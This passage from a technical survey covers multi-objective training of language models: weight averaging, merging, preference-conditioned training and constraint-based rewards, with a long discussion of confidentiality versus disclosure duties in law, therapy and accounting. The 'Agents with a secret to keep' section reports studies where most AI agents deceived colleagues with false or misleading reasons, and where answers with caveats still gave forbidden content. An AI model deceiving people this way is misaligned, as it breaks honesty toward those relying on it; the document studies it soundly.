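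Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, found much larger failures. They trained two specialists from Qwen3-4B-Base, one in mathematics and one in programming, using example answers instead of rewards. As the programming specialist's share of the average grew, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 85 per cent to below 50. No intermediate share gave a model that matched both specialists.

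In another experiment, they wanted a model that would reason at length when a prompt asked it to think and answer briefly when it didn't, so they averaged a specialist in long reasoning with a specialist in short answers. The averaged model lost the distinction between the two kinds of prompt. Its answers to both tended towards the same length, and whether they were long or short depended largely on which specialist had the larger share in the average.

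These specialists also had a shared starting point, but that helps only if they stay reasonably close to it. Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to drift from that point, and they found large drops in accuracy along the straight line between specialists. This is consistent with the earlier finding that soups still worked when training time was doubled. Rame and colleagues trained their language specialists through small adapters, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training on large sets of example answers may well move a model much further.

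### Training models so that they can be averaged

Several research groups still average the models, but first train each one a little on the other objectives as well as its own. This protects the models less from interference between objectives than fully separate training does, but it keeps their parameters closer together.

Bone Soup, the method of Xie and colleagues, trains each model on a mixture of rewards in which one objective dominates. With two objectives and a dominant preference weight of 0.7, one model trains at 0.7 and 0.3 and the other at 0.3 and 0.7. The shares must then allow for the mixing that has already taken place. For a user who wants 0.6 on the first objective, the first model's share s has to satisfy

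0.7 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s) = 0.6

so s is 0.75. In the quadratic example, models trained at 0.6 and 0.4 average to (2, −0.58), which is very close to the best point, (2, −0.6).

A user who wants 0.8 on the first objective needs shares of 1.25 and −0.25, which means extrapolating beyond the two models. Extrapolating far is risky. When Shi and colleagues made an ordinary soup with shares of 5 and −4, it repeated a single word over and over.

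Xie and colleagues tested six pairs of objectives. They measured hypervolume as the area that a front covers, so here higher figures are better.

| Objectives | Model | Rewarded soup | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Llama 2 7B | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | Llama 2 7B | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | Llama 2 7B | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factual and relevant answers | T5-large | 0.28 | 0.35 |
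| Complete and relevant answers | T5-large | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factual and complete answers | T5-large | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The gains range from about 5 per cent to more than 80. They may not all come from the mixed rewards, because Bone Soup also pushes the averaged model further from its starting point by an amount tuned on validation data. The adjustment to the shares matters too. When Xie and colleagues used the raw preference weights as shares, the result was worse than a rewarded soup on the pair of objectives for factual and complete answers, and only slightly better on the other two question-answering pairs. The developer also has to choose the dominant preference weight. Xie and colleagues chose it by training for a fifth of the usual steps at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

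Kim and colleagues applied the same idea to training data. They replaced the specialist mathematics and programming models with two models, each trained on a mix of 70 per cent one subject and 30 per cent the other. Averages of these models did well on both subjects across a wide range of weightings. The same 70–30 split also preserved the difference between long reasoning and short answers, so the averaged model could still follow the instruction in the prompt.

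Their full method, mixture-trained merging, repeats the process in rounds. In the first round, they train pure specialists and test many averages of them. The average with the best overall score becomes the starting point for the next round, which keeps the models from drifting apart over a long training run. For each objective, they also use the same tests to find an average that does well on it while keeping the others at or above a set level, and they train the next model for that objective on the corresponding data mixture. Kim and colleagues report that this beats ordinary merging on mathematics, programming and instruction-following, with both Qwen3-4B-Base and OLMo-7B.

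*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) goes further by training the averaged model itself. Its method, LambdaMix, attaches one adapter per objective to a frozen model. Each training step chooses a set of preference weights, which determine both the adapters' shares in the model that writes the responses and how much each reward counts in scoring those responses. The combined score is then used to update all the adapters. Training begins with equal preference weights and gradually includes more extreme ones.

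When a user asks for a 50–50 balance, LambdaMix has already trained the model at about that balance. It also avoids the a × b problem inside each layer. A low-rank adapter is a product of two tables of numbers, and LambdaMix averages the products instead of the tables.

On helpfulness and harmlessness, LambdaMix covered a larger area than ordinary averaging of adapters on all four models tested. With Qwen3.5-9B, its hypervolume was 0.87, against 0.78 for the best alternative, a model given the preference weights in its prompt. With equal preference weights, it scored higher on both objectives than all ten models that Karouzos and Aletras had trained separately at fixed weights. Varying only the adapters' shares or only the rewards' preference weights worked less well than varying both. On Olmo 3 7B, however, a system that routes between separate adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.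 All these scores came from reward models, so the gains may partly reflect quirks of those models.

### Alternatives to averaging

A developer can also keep a separate policy for each balance of objectives. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) do this for simulated robots in *LEMUR*. Their system learns a separate reward from each of several teachers, who might prefer fast movement or low effort, then trains six policies at once, each with its own preference weights. The policies learn from a shared store of experience, and removing it hurt performance more than any other change the team tried. Adikari and colleagues criticise rewarded soups for combining objectives only after training, instead of learning the rewards and the trade-off together.

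Their system clearly outperformed a single policy trained on the plain average of the learned rewards, which made little progress. But the comparison favours a set of policies, because each teacher's score is the best result from any policy in the set. A set with one fast policy and one gentle policy could score well for both teachers even if no single policy suited both. In a small test with real human feedback, one policy appeared to balance the two teachers' preferences, although the researchers acted as the teachers.

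Storing a policy for every balance of objectives is impractical for a language model with many users. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) train one model to take the preference weights as input. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats four steps.

1. Draw preference weights at random, such as 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, and write them at the start of the prompt.
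2. Have the model write two responses.
3. Score both responses by the weighted sum of their rewards.
4. Adjust the model to make the response with the higher total more likely relative to the other.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses and measures how their probabilities change relative to the reference model. After training, a user changes the balance by typing different numbers. This avoids averaging parameters, which would take a lot of computation if every request came with its own balance.

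Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO with two small PaLM 2 models from Google, on helpfulness against harmlessness and on two qualities of summaries. They gave the competing methods similar amounts of computing. MO-ODPO produced better trade-offs than standard rewarded soups across the whole front. It did not completely beat soups made from specialists also trained with online DPO. Those soups scored highest on each separate objective and covered a wider range, though Gupta and colleagues judge their compromises to be worse. Part of MO-ODPO's advantage over standard soups therefore comes from the training algorithm, and a developer can improve a soup just by training better specialists.

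Putting preference weights in the prompt doesn't always give the user much control. In the Qwen3.5-9B experiment, Karouzos and Aletras found that changing the weights from one extreme to the other moved a prompt-conditioned model's helpfulness score by only 0.30, compared with 1.93 for LambdaMix. They trained the prompt-conditioned model with a different algorithm from MO-ODPO, so the result doesn't show that a model trained with MO-ODPO would respond as weakly.

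MO-ODPO still ranks responses by a weighted sum, so silence and disclosure would tie at equal preference weights, as they do under reward mixing. The model could learn to follow the weights in its prompt exactly and still have no good reply when they are equal.

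## Confidentiality and disclosure: duties that half-measures do not satisfy

An assistant may know that a driver has blackouts and have to either keep this secret or reveal it. The objectives of confidentiality and disclosure seem impossible to blend in this case. The argument that they cannot be blended has four premises.

1. In the case at hand, each duty is all-or-nothing. Telling part of the secret doesn't keep the rest of it safe, and a warning too vague to act on protects nobody.
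2. The acts that fulfil the two duties exclude each other.
3. A model trained on a weighted sum of the two duties' rewards will choose between the extreme replies at random, drop a hint, or splice both extremes into one reply.
4. Random choice breaches one duty each time, a splice breaches confidentiality, and a hint can breach both duties.

If all four hold, the model breaches at least one duty in every such case and sometimes breaches both.

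The "at least one" conclusion follows from the second premise alone and would be just as true of a wise human adviser. The case against mixing is therefore that it can breach both duties when a clear decision would have breached only one, and that it can leave the choice between them to chance when the facts of the case should settle it.

The third premise is too strong as it stands, because rewards can vary from case to case. Suppose that silence scores 1 for confidentiality, and that disclosure scores s, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how dangerous the driver's condition is. With a preference weight of w on confidentiality, silence has a mixed reward of w and disclosure has (1 − w) × s. Disclosure has the higher reward when

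s > w / (1 − w)

With w at 0.4, the model should disclose conditions with a danger score above about 0.67 and keep quiet about the rest. A weighted sum can therefore produce a case rule if the disclosure reward measures danger accurately. But the closeness penalty keeps the trained model from following the rule exactly. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier driver calculation, the model would keep silent about even the most dangerous condition 12 per cent of the time.

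### How much of a secret to tell

One objection to the first premise is that disclosure often comes in degrees. The assistant could tell the manager that the driver shouldn't drive for now, without mentioning the blackouts. It could tell one authorised person, such as the company doctor. It could also report that an unnamed driver has a dangerous condition.

Telling the manager only what is needed is better than telling everything, but it isn't a compromise between silence and disclosure. Suppose the manager needs some minimum of information, T, before taking the driver off the road. Revealing less than T is worse than silence, because it exposes something about the driver and protects nobody. Revealing more than T is worse than revealing exactly T, because the extra information adds no protection. Only silence and T are left on the Pareto front. Maximizing a weighted sum can lead to T if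 the confidentiality reward gives credit for each detail left out, but the choice between T and silence is still all-or-nothing.

This reasoning assumes that the manager either acts or doesn't. If each extra detail made the manager slightly more likely to order a medical check, intermediate amounts of detail could also be on the front, and the first premise would fail.

Leaving out the name works in some settings. In a fleet of 200 drivers, a report about an unnamed driver gives the manager a reason to screen everybody without identifying anyone. In a fleet of four, the same report puts the driver under strong suspicion. If the assistant gives it in reply to a question about this driver, it identifies the driver as clearly as the name would.

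### When an open refusal is enough

Whether the second premise holds depends on what each duty requires. In *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations*, Aires, Granada and colleagues (2019) describe two norms as mutually exclusive when complying with one means breaching the other. They give several causes, taken from a legal scholar's work on treaties. The simplest is that one norm requires an act that another forbids. A less obvious cause is that one norm requires an act and another forbids a step needed to perform it. For example, a ship can't fulfil a duty to help people in danger if they are in an area it may not enter.

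If the assistant has a duty to tell the manager, the conflict is of the simplest kind and can't be avoided. If its duty is to protect other road users, the duties conflict only when protecting them requires telling the manager. It doesn't if the driver agrees to stop driving or can see the doctor the same day.

The assistant might also have only a duty not to mislead the manager. Then it can decline openly to discuss health and breach neither duty, but only if it declines often enough. Suppose 5 per cent of drivers have a dangerous condition, and the assistant always declines to discuss those drivers. Let d be the share of healthy drivers whom it also declines to discuss. After a refusal, the probability that the driver has a dangerous condition is

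0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × d)

When d is 1, the manager learns nothing from the refusal and the probability stays at 5 per cent. It rises to 34 per cent when d is 0.1 and to 100 per cent when d is 0.

A blanket refusal therefore satisfies both confidentiality and honesty, but not a duty to warn, because warning someone requires telling them about the danger.

### Whether a coin flip can be fair

Choosing at random is sometimes the right thing to do. In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome argued that when several people have equal claims to something they can't share, such as a single donated kidney, a lottery is fair because it gives each an equal chance. On this view, flipping a coin between duties could be defensible when the people owed each duty have equally strong claims.

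A driver with a mild condition and the people who share the road with them may have almost equally strong claims. When the driver could kill somebody at any moment, one claim is much weaker, and a lottery would still give it a 50 per cent chance.

A fair lottery must also happen only once and settle the matter, but a model draws again each time somebody asks. In the earlier calculation, a preference weight of 0.6 on confidentiality left about a 12 per cent chance of disclosure per reply. A manager who asks in ten separate conversations then has more than a 70 per cent chance of learning the secret. At equal preference weights, the model will almost always disclose it at least once in ten conversations. It may stay silent several times before then, while the driver remains on the road. Random choice can therefore fail both duties, first by withholding a warning and then by exposing the driver.

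### Dilemmas, outweighed duties and compromises

Philosophers disagree about whether two real duties can conflict at all. The puzzle consists of four statements that can't all be true.

1. The assistant ought to keep the secret.
2. The assistant ought to disclose it.
3. Anyone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both.
4. Anyone who ought to do something is able to do it.

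The first three imply that the assistant ought to both keep the secret and disclose it. The fourth then implies that it can do both, which is impossible.

W. D. Ross would reject one of the first two statements. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he held that keeping promises and preventing harm are prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger duty opposes it. When they conflict, only the stronger one is a duty all things considered. The weaker one still has some force, so somebody who breaks a promise to prevent a serious accident should feel some compunction and try to make it up to the person they let down.

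Ross's view is the philosophical view closest to a weighted sum, because he thought people have to judge which duty is stronger. But he denied that any general rule could fix the relative strength of duties in advance, as a preference weight does. The judgement also leads to a single act, chosen for that case.

Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), rejected the third statement. He argued that both duties can remain in force, and that regret about the one left undone is reasonable even after the best possible choice. Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), argued that a dilemma doesn't show that the underlying rules are inconsistent. She compared them to a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. Players can follow both rules in many deals, but not when a red ace meets a black two.

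Marcus concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts seldom arise. The haulage company could have the assistant tell every driver, before they confide anything, that it will report conditions that make driving dangerous. A driver who then mentions blackouts has not been promised secrecy. But some drivers will say nothing, and the company will never learn about their blackouts.

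A compromise can also be legitimate without being a half-measure. *On Complicity and Compromise* (Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, 2013) distinguishes three forms. The parties can substitute a new option for what each originally wanted, do only what both accept, or combine part of what each side wants. Referring the manager to the company doctor is a substitution. Urging the driver to stop driving is something that both duties support. Combining suits a coalition government, which can adopt one party's tax policy and the other's housing policy. It fails for the blackouts because there is only one fact to reveal or withhold, so combining the two sides produces a splice.

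### Lawyers

Several professions have had to write rules for this conflict. The American Bar Association publishes model rules that US states adopt in their own versions. Under Model Rule 1.6, a lawyer must keep secret anything connected with a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the work itself implies permission, or one of seven exceptions applies. The first exception allows disclosure "to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Two others cover serious financial harm from a client's crime or fraud, and the rest cover matters such as court orders and the lawyer's own defence. Under any of these exceptions, the lawyer may reveal only as much as they reasonably believe necessary.

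The first exception used to require that the death or injury be imminent. FindLaw's *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers' Competing Obligations* gives the example of a company that dumps plutonium, which will poison the groundwater but perhaps not for years. Under the old wording, the company's lawyer had to keep quiet. The ABA's comment on the newer version, which the Oregon State Bar quotes, describes a client who has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if doing so is necessary to reduce a present and substantial risk that people who drink the water will get a life-threatening disease.

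Under the comments to the Kansas rule, in Kansas Courts' *1.6 Client-Lawyer Relationship*, a lawyer should first try to persuade the client to remove the danger and, if that fails, should disclose no more than necessary. A lawyer who decides against disclosure doesn't breach the rule, because the exceptions use the word "may". Some states are stricter. North Dakota Courts' *Rule 1.6 Confidentiality of Information* (2016) requires disclosure when necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. So does the Illinois rule, as the Illinois State Bar Association's *Professional Conduct Advisory Opinion* notes.

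Comparing two frauds shows that Rule 1.6 isn't a weighted average of secrecy and harm prevented. Suppose two clients each plan a fraud that will cost its victims ten million dollars, but only one is using the lawyer's services to commit it. Disclosure would reveal the same amount and prevent the same loss in both cases, so any weighted sum of the two gives the same result for both clients. The rule, however, lets the lawyer report the client who is using the lawyer's services and, unless another exception applies, requires the lawyer to keep the other client's secret. A developer could add a third reward based on whether the client is using the lawyer's services, but it would have to work as an on-off condition, because without that use even a billion-dollar loss alone doesn't permit disclosure.

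### Therapists

The best-known court decision on the conflict is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman, whom he didn't name but who was readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help have Poddar committed to hospital. They took him into custody but released him after deciding that he was rational, and the head of psychiatry then ordered no further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

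If the allegations were true, the therapists had taken a half-measure that failed both duties, because they revealed Poddar's confidence to the police but still left Tarasoff in danger.

The court held that her parents could sue the therapists for failing to protect her, though it didn't decide whether the therapists had been negligent. Once a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, notifying the police or doing something else. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, doubted that the law should require more than telling the police.

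The court weighed patients' privacy and the benefits of confidential treatment against public safety to decide where secrecy should end: "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." It did not ask therapists to strike an average in each case. Therapists must keep the confidence until the danger reaches that limit, and then they must act, while protecting as much of the patient's privacy as the danger allows. The court didn't want them to report threats routinely, because patients carry out few of the threats they make.

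A trigger of this kind works only as well as people can judge whether a case meets it. Professional associations told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. The court replied that some unnecessary warnings were acceptable for the sake of saving lives. It also noted a duty that already existed and applies directly to the driver, which is that a doctor must warn a patient whose condition makes driving dangerous to others. That warning reveals nothing to anyone else.

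### Accountants

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes the code behind accountants' rules on non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR). *Exploring the IESBA Code Installment 8 of 12 NOCLAR for PAIBs*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), sets out the steps for accountants employed by a business. They first try to understand the suspected breach, then raise it with their immediate superior, or with the next level up if the superior is involved. If a breach is imminent and would substantially harm investors, creditors or the public, they may go straight to an authority. According to IFAC's *NOCLAR Overview*, auditors may bypass a client's management only in exceptional circumstances.

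An accountant can consider disclosing a breach to an authority when the accountant has reason to believe that it amounts to substantial harm. IESBA (2026) gives examples such as products that endanger public health. The decision depends on whether an appropriate authority can act, whether the law protects the accountant from liability and retaliation, and whether disclosure would put anyone in physical danger. According to ICAEW's *Guidance on NOCLAR*, an auditor in England and Wales who concludes that disclosure is in the public interest must disclose the breach, even if no law requires it.

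The accountants' rules resemble a weighted sum more than the lawyers' do, because accountants have to consider several factors together. But they weigh those factors to decide whether to disclose, and no combination calls for half a disclosure. Some facts also can't be outweighed. CPA Australia tells its members that they can't report a breach to an authority if doing so would be against the law, and it makes no exception for serious harm.

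IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code Installment 9 of 12 NOCLAR for PAPPs* explains that, under the NOCLAR rules, disclosure to an appropriate authority doesn't count as a breach of confidentiality. A weighted sum would still deduct something for the disclosure. The rules avoid the conflict by limiting the duty of confidentiality itself, so the second premise of the argument no longer holds in the most serious cases.

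The standard leaves a lot to individual judgement because, as Strategic Finance's *New Global Standard for Disclosure of Illegal Acts* points out, it doesn't explain what counts as "exceptional circumstances" or "substantial harm". Two careful accountants could therefore handle the same case differently, but neither would have a reason to only hint at what they know.

### Agents with a secret to keep

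Three studies from 2026 give some evidence of how language models handle such duties. All three tested finished models rather than training one on a blend of confidentiality and disclosure rewards, so they can't show what such training would produce.

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) built a simulated company in which AI agents assign work on behalf of four employees. Alice and Carol are data scientists, Bob is an engineer and Dan is a product manager. One task needs Bob and a data scientist, and the other needs Dan and a data scientist, so either Alice or Carol has to work with Bob. Both privately refuse because Bob has repeatedly harassed colleagues and made sexist comments. Both have confided this to colleagues outside the team, and their agents can read those messages.

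The agents receive only a broad instruction to handle the assignment and an order not to reveal or hint at anything their employee shared privately. Dan's agent chairs the discussion and asks anyone who turns down a task what the actual obstacle is. The available messages also show that Alice and Carol are poorly prepared for the task with Dan, so an agent can't honestly argue that its employee is the best person for it.

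An agent that wants the task with Dan has four options, which it can combine during the discussion.

- It can give a false or misleading reason, which keeps the secret but is dishonest.
- It can reveal that its employee is avoiding Bob, which is honest but breaks the confidence.
- It can decline to give a reason, which is honest and discreet but leaves the work unassigned unless the other agent gives way.
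- It can accept the task with Bob, which fails the employee it represents.

The agents had no duty to warn anyone about Bob, so their conflict is milder than the driver's. An open refusal would have satisfied both honesty and confidentiality.

Taraz and colleagues ran the main version ten times with each of seven open-weight models, which gave 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Forty-one of them made false claims, such as saying that Alice was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 said nothing false but misled their colleagues by presenting some other true consideration as their reason. So 107 of the 135 deceived their colleagues without being instructed to. The other 28 avoided deception, mostly by declining to explain themselves.

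Deception didn't usually get the work assigned. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with a valid assignment, and in five of those, one agent accepted the task with Bob without a dispute. In the other 65 runs, both agents wanted to avoid him, and only 11 ended with a valid assignment. In most of the rest, neither agent gave way.

Taraz and colleagues then varied the strength of the confidentiality instruction. The table gives shares of the 140 agents at each level. An agent could both deceive its colleagues and disclose the secret, and a few never argued for the task with Dan.

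| Confidentiality instruction | Disclosed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misled with true statements | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Medium (main version) | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strict | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

The medium instruction protected the secret much better, but the share of agents that didn't deceive fell by almost half. Strengthening the duty of confidentiality had made the agents less honest, a duty the instructions hadn't mentioned. The strict instruction then almost eliminated disclosure without a further rise in deception, so better confidentiality didn't always come with more deception. Deception changed little when the strict instruction also included an order never to lie on Alice's behalf.

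Many disclosures were half-measures. Of the 41 agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob in the main version, only five mentioned the harassment or a threat to quit over it. The others typically called the pairing a "hard constraint" without giving the reason, usually in a channel Bob could read. That exposed Alice or Carol to Bob without explaining the refusal to their colleagues. The agents had often checked their messages for names and incidents, but not for what a reader could infer from them.

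Agents sometimes proposed a coin flip to decide who would work with Bob. Alice and Carol had much the same claim to avoid him, so this was a good case for a lottery. The agents usually refused, and they flipped the coin in only two runs. In one of those, the losing agent kept its claim anyway.

How an agent deceives also depends on what excuses it has. In another version, Alice's agent could accept a meeting that clashed with Bob's only free time. GPT-5.6 Sol presented this movable meeting as a fixed obstacle in 8 of 10 runs, though it had avoided deception in 11 of 20 cases in the main version. The version with the movable meeting used the strict confidentiality instruction, which may explain part of the change.

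All these results come from one invented workplace, and Taraz and colleagues don't claim that the rates would be the same elsewhere. The experiment shows that capable models can respond to conflicting duties with misleading half-measures. It doesn't identify the training that caused this, because the researchers don't know what mixture of rewards shaped each model.

### Professional rules in benchmark tests

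In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested whether models follow professional rules on honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. They used 24 professional and regulatory documents to write 107 scenarios from medicine, law, finance and national security. Some scenarios tested the default rule and others its exceptions. Across 12 models, the recommended actions matched the rules 95.9 per cent of the time. Models rarely made errors about exceptions, and the more common error was following the default rule when an exception applied.

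The models were much less consistent in the reasons they gave. Only 46 per cent of answers cited the correct professional rule, ranging from 26 per cent for the weakest model to 77 per cent for the strongest. Most of the rest appealed to general principles. A model can reach the right action that way in ordinary cases and still lack the rule it would need in borderline ones.

To test that boundary more directly, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi ran a second experiment with low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same case. Both versions fell on the same side of the professional limit, so the correct action didn't change. In the medical confidentiality cases, the doctor should have kept the secret in both versions, but ten of the 12 models kept it less reliably when the stakes were high. Gemma 3 27B's score fell from 92.5 to 30 per cent.

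This is the behaviour to expect from a model that weighs the severity of harm against secrecy. A model that followed a rule with a trigger would have kept the secret in both versions, unless its trigger was set at a lower level of danger than in the professional codes. The models may have had such a trigger, and two levels of stakes aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. No doctor or lawyer checked the scenarios, and other language models graded the answers.

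The grading gave half a point to hedged answers that fell between two actions. This is reasonable for many questions, but when a duty is all-or-nothing, it gives credit to answers that do not fulfil the duty, and training a model on such scores would reward hedging.

Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) graded answers with warnings more strictly in *TenetBench*. They wrote 3,433 requests that conflict with specific clauses in fifteen Russian-language professional codes, and paired each with a legitimate request from the same situation. An answer that breached the clause counted as a breach however many caveats it included. They tested 14 combinations of models and reasoning settings on 279 of the conflicting requests. The best, Claude Sonnet 5, avoided a breach in 85 per cent of cases, and the worst in 12 per cent.

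Of the 551 answers that included a warning but no refusal, 73 per cent still contained the forbidden content. The answers that did so are splices, and they would make a model look cautious in any test that counted warnings.

The models did best on clauses that protect confidential information, avoiding a breach 61 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent on all other clauses. They did this by finding more ways to do what the user had asked without breaching the clause (44 per cent of confidentiality cases, against 10 per cent elsewhere), not by refusing more often. So models can sometimes protect confidential information and still do the task, but each of these requests involved a single clause, and none set confidentiality against a duty to disclose.

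The 11 lower-scoring models also complied with prohibitions about twice as often as with obligations (29 per cent against 14 per cent), while the top three complied with both at almost the same rate. A duty to keep a secret is usually a prohibition and a duty to disclose a danger is usually an obligation, so a weaker model may favour silence before anyone trains it on either duty. If it does, rewarding silence and disclosure equally would not correct that bias.

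## Limits, priorities and conditions instead of a weighted sum

If a haulage company's assistant chooses at random between silence and disclosure, the company can try to prevent this by no longer adding the two duties' scores together. It could instead judge each reply by the duty it serves worse, set a minimum score for one duty, give one duty priority over the other, or choose which duty applies based on the facts of the case. These rules lead to different answers about the driver with blackouts, and each can fail.

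### Scoring by the weaker objective

A weighted sum lets a very good score on one objective make up for a very bad score on another. Taking the lower of the two scores prevents this. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train policies this way:

choose the policy with the highest value of min(average reward 1, average reward 2)

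The Tchebycheff score, which Qiu and colleagues recommend, brings in preference weights. It measures how far each objective falls short of the best result any policy could get on it, multiplies each shortfall by the objective's preference weight, and keeps the largest:

Tchebycheff score = largest of (preference weight × shortfall)

A smaller Tchebycheff score is better. The table shows both rules applied to the driver example, assuming equal preference weights and a month's wait to see the company doctor.

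| Reply | Confidentiality | Disclosure | Weighted sum | Lower score | Tchebycheff score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep silent | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Disclose | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hint | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Refer (works badly) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.275 |
| Fair coin flip, judged by its averages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The referral is the best single reply under both rules, although no weighted sum would choose it. But if the company applies the rules to average scores, the coin flip beats the referral under both. Park and colleagues' method also uses average scores. In their example with three actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the best policy picks the first two with equal probability and never picks the third.

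The Tchebycheff score has the same weakness when it is applied to averages. With a preference weight of 0.7 on confidentiality, the best policy in the driver example keeps silent 70 per cent of the time and discloses 30 per cent of the time. Changing the weight no longer switches the policy abruptly from one behaviour to the other, but it only changes how often each occurs. Qiu and colleagues prove that the Tchebycheff score can reach every Pareto optimal policy even when policies are not allowed to randomise. However, their training algorithms rely on mixtures of policies, and they leave the deterministic case as an open problem.

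A developer can avoid the coin flip by using the lower of each reply's two scores as the reward. Suppose again that the reference model keeps silent or discloses with probability 0.4 each, and hints or refers the manager with probability 0.1 each. With β at 0.1, the best policy refers the manager 76 per cent of the time, hints 17 per cent, and keeps silent or discloses about 3 per cent each. Under an equally weighted sum, the best policy referred the manager only 7 per cent of the time.

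The rule does badly when there is no doctor. It then favours the hint, which scores at least 0.3 on both duties, while silence and disclosure each score 0 on one. If the reference model hints 20 per cent of the time, the trained model hints 83 per cent of the time. Scoring by the weaker objective therefore favours half-measures whenever they get partial credit. If the developer instead gives the hint 0 on both duties, because a partly revealed secret protects nobody, all three replies tie at 0 and the rule doesn't distinguish between them.

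### A sum that works like "and"

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep the sum but transform each reward before adding. They choose a reference response for each objective, one that is just good enough, and count a response as good if people would prefer it to that reference. The gap between the two responses' scores gives the probability of this, just as in ordinary reward-model training, and the transformed reward is its logarithm:

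transformed reward = ln(probability that people prefer the response to the reference)

Adding log probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum is the log of the chance that the response is good on every objective.

Suppose one response has a 90 per cent chance of being good on each of two objectives, and another has a 45 per cent chance on the first and 99 per cent on the second. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, because the second response's high score on one objective offsets its low score on the other. After the transform, the combined reward reflects the chance of being good on both objectives, which is 81 per cent for the first response and about 45 per cent for the second, so the balanced response ranks higher.

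The transform also reduces the benefit of improving a response that is already good. With a β of 1, going from a 99 per cent chance to 99.9 per cent makes a response ten times as likely relative to the alternatives under raw rewards, but only 1.01 times as likely under transformed rewards.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. The transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums at every distance from the reference model. They counted a response as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both objectives. This is close to what the transform is designed to achieve, so the test favoured it somewhat. In a separate test on harmlessness alone, the transform made the model less likely to tell users to consult a therapist, doctor or lawyer, a habit of Anthropic's early assistants.

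The method needs well-chosen reference responses. They act as preference weights, because an objective with a low reference score soon stops influencing training, which then concentrates on the other objective. When Wang and colleagues used the same fixed reference score for every prompt, results were worse than with no transform.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that, for a given response, judgements on the different objectives are independent. This assumption fails when fulfilling one duty means breaking the other. If we read the hint's scores as probabilities, multiplying them gives a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent chance that it satisfies both duties. But the hint can't warn the manager without giving the secret away, so the real chance is zero.

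### Unstable training

Non-linear scores can also be hard to train on. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) tried several with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, and found no version that was both stable and useful. One score, meant to focus on whichever objective was doing worst, behaved like a weighted sum at a mild setting and made training unstable at a strong one.

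Another score, from bargaining theory, weighted each objective by the inverse of its margin above a worst-case value. If the true margin is 0.10 and the model estimates 0.05, the weight doubles. Such errors are unavoidable early in training. A hybrid applied the non-linear rule to only some updates, but switching suddenly between rules caused new instability.

Ambadkar and colleagues blame the way PPO limits each update. Once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction, 20 per cent in their experiments, moving it further in that direction no longer improves PPO's objective. They argue that this limit suits updates proportional to the advantage, and that non-linear scores disrupt this proportionality in ways that vary from batch to batch.

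Ambadkar and colleagues' evidence comes from simulated robots and similar control tasks. They did not test the Tchebycheff score, but suggest it as future work. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, did train PPO policies with a smoothed Tchebycheff score, on the task of allocating resources in a simulated city. Wang and colleagues also used PPO successfully, possibly because they transformed the reward of each finished response and left the algorithm unchanged, whereas Ambadkar and colleagues put the non-linear step inside the algorithm.

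### Setting a limit

Instead of combining two objectives into one score, a developer can maximise one and set a limit on the other. *Safe RLHF* uses this approach for helpfulness and harmlessness. A cost model scores how harmful each response is, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe, and the ideal is to

maximise average helpfulness, with cost ≤ 0 for every response

As *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains, this is hard to achieve with a neural network because it covers every response the model could possibly give. *Safe RLHF* therefore limits the average instead:

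maximise average helpfulness, with average cost + d ≤ 0

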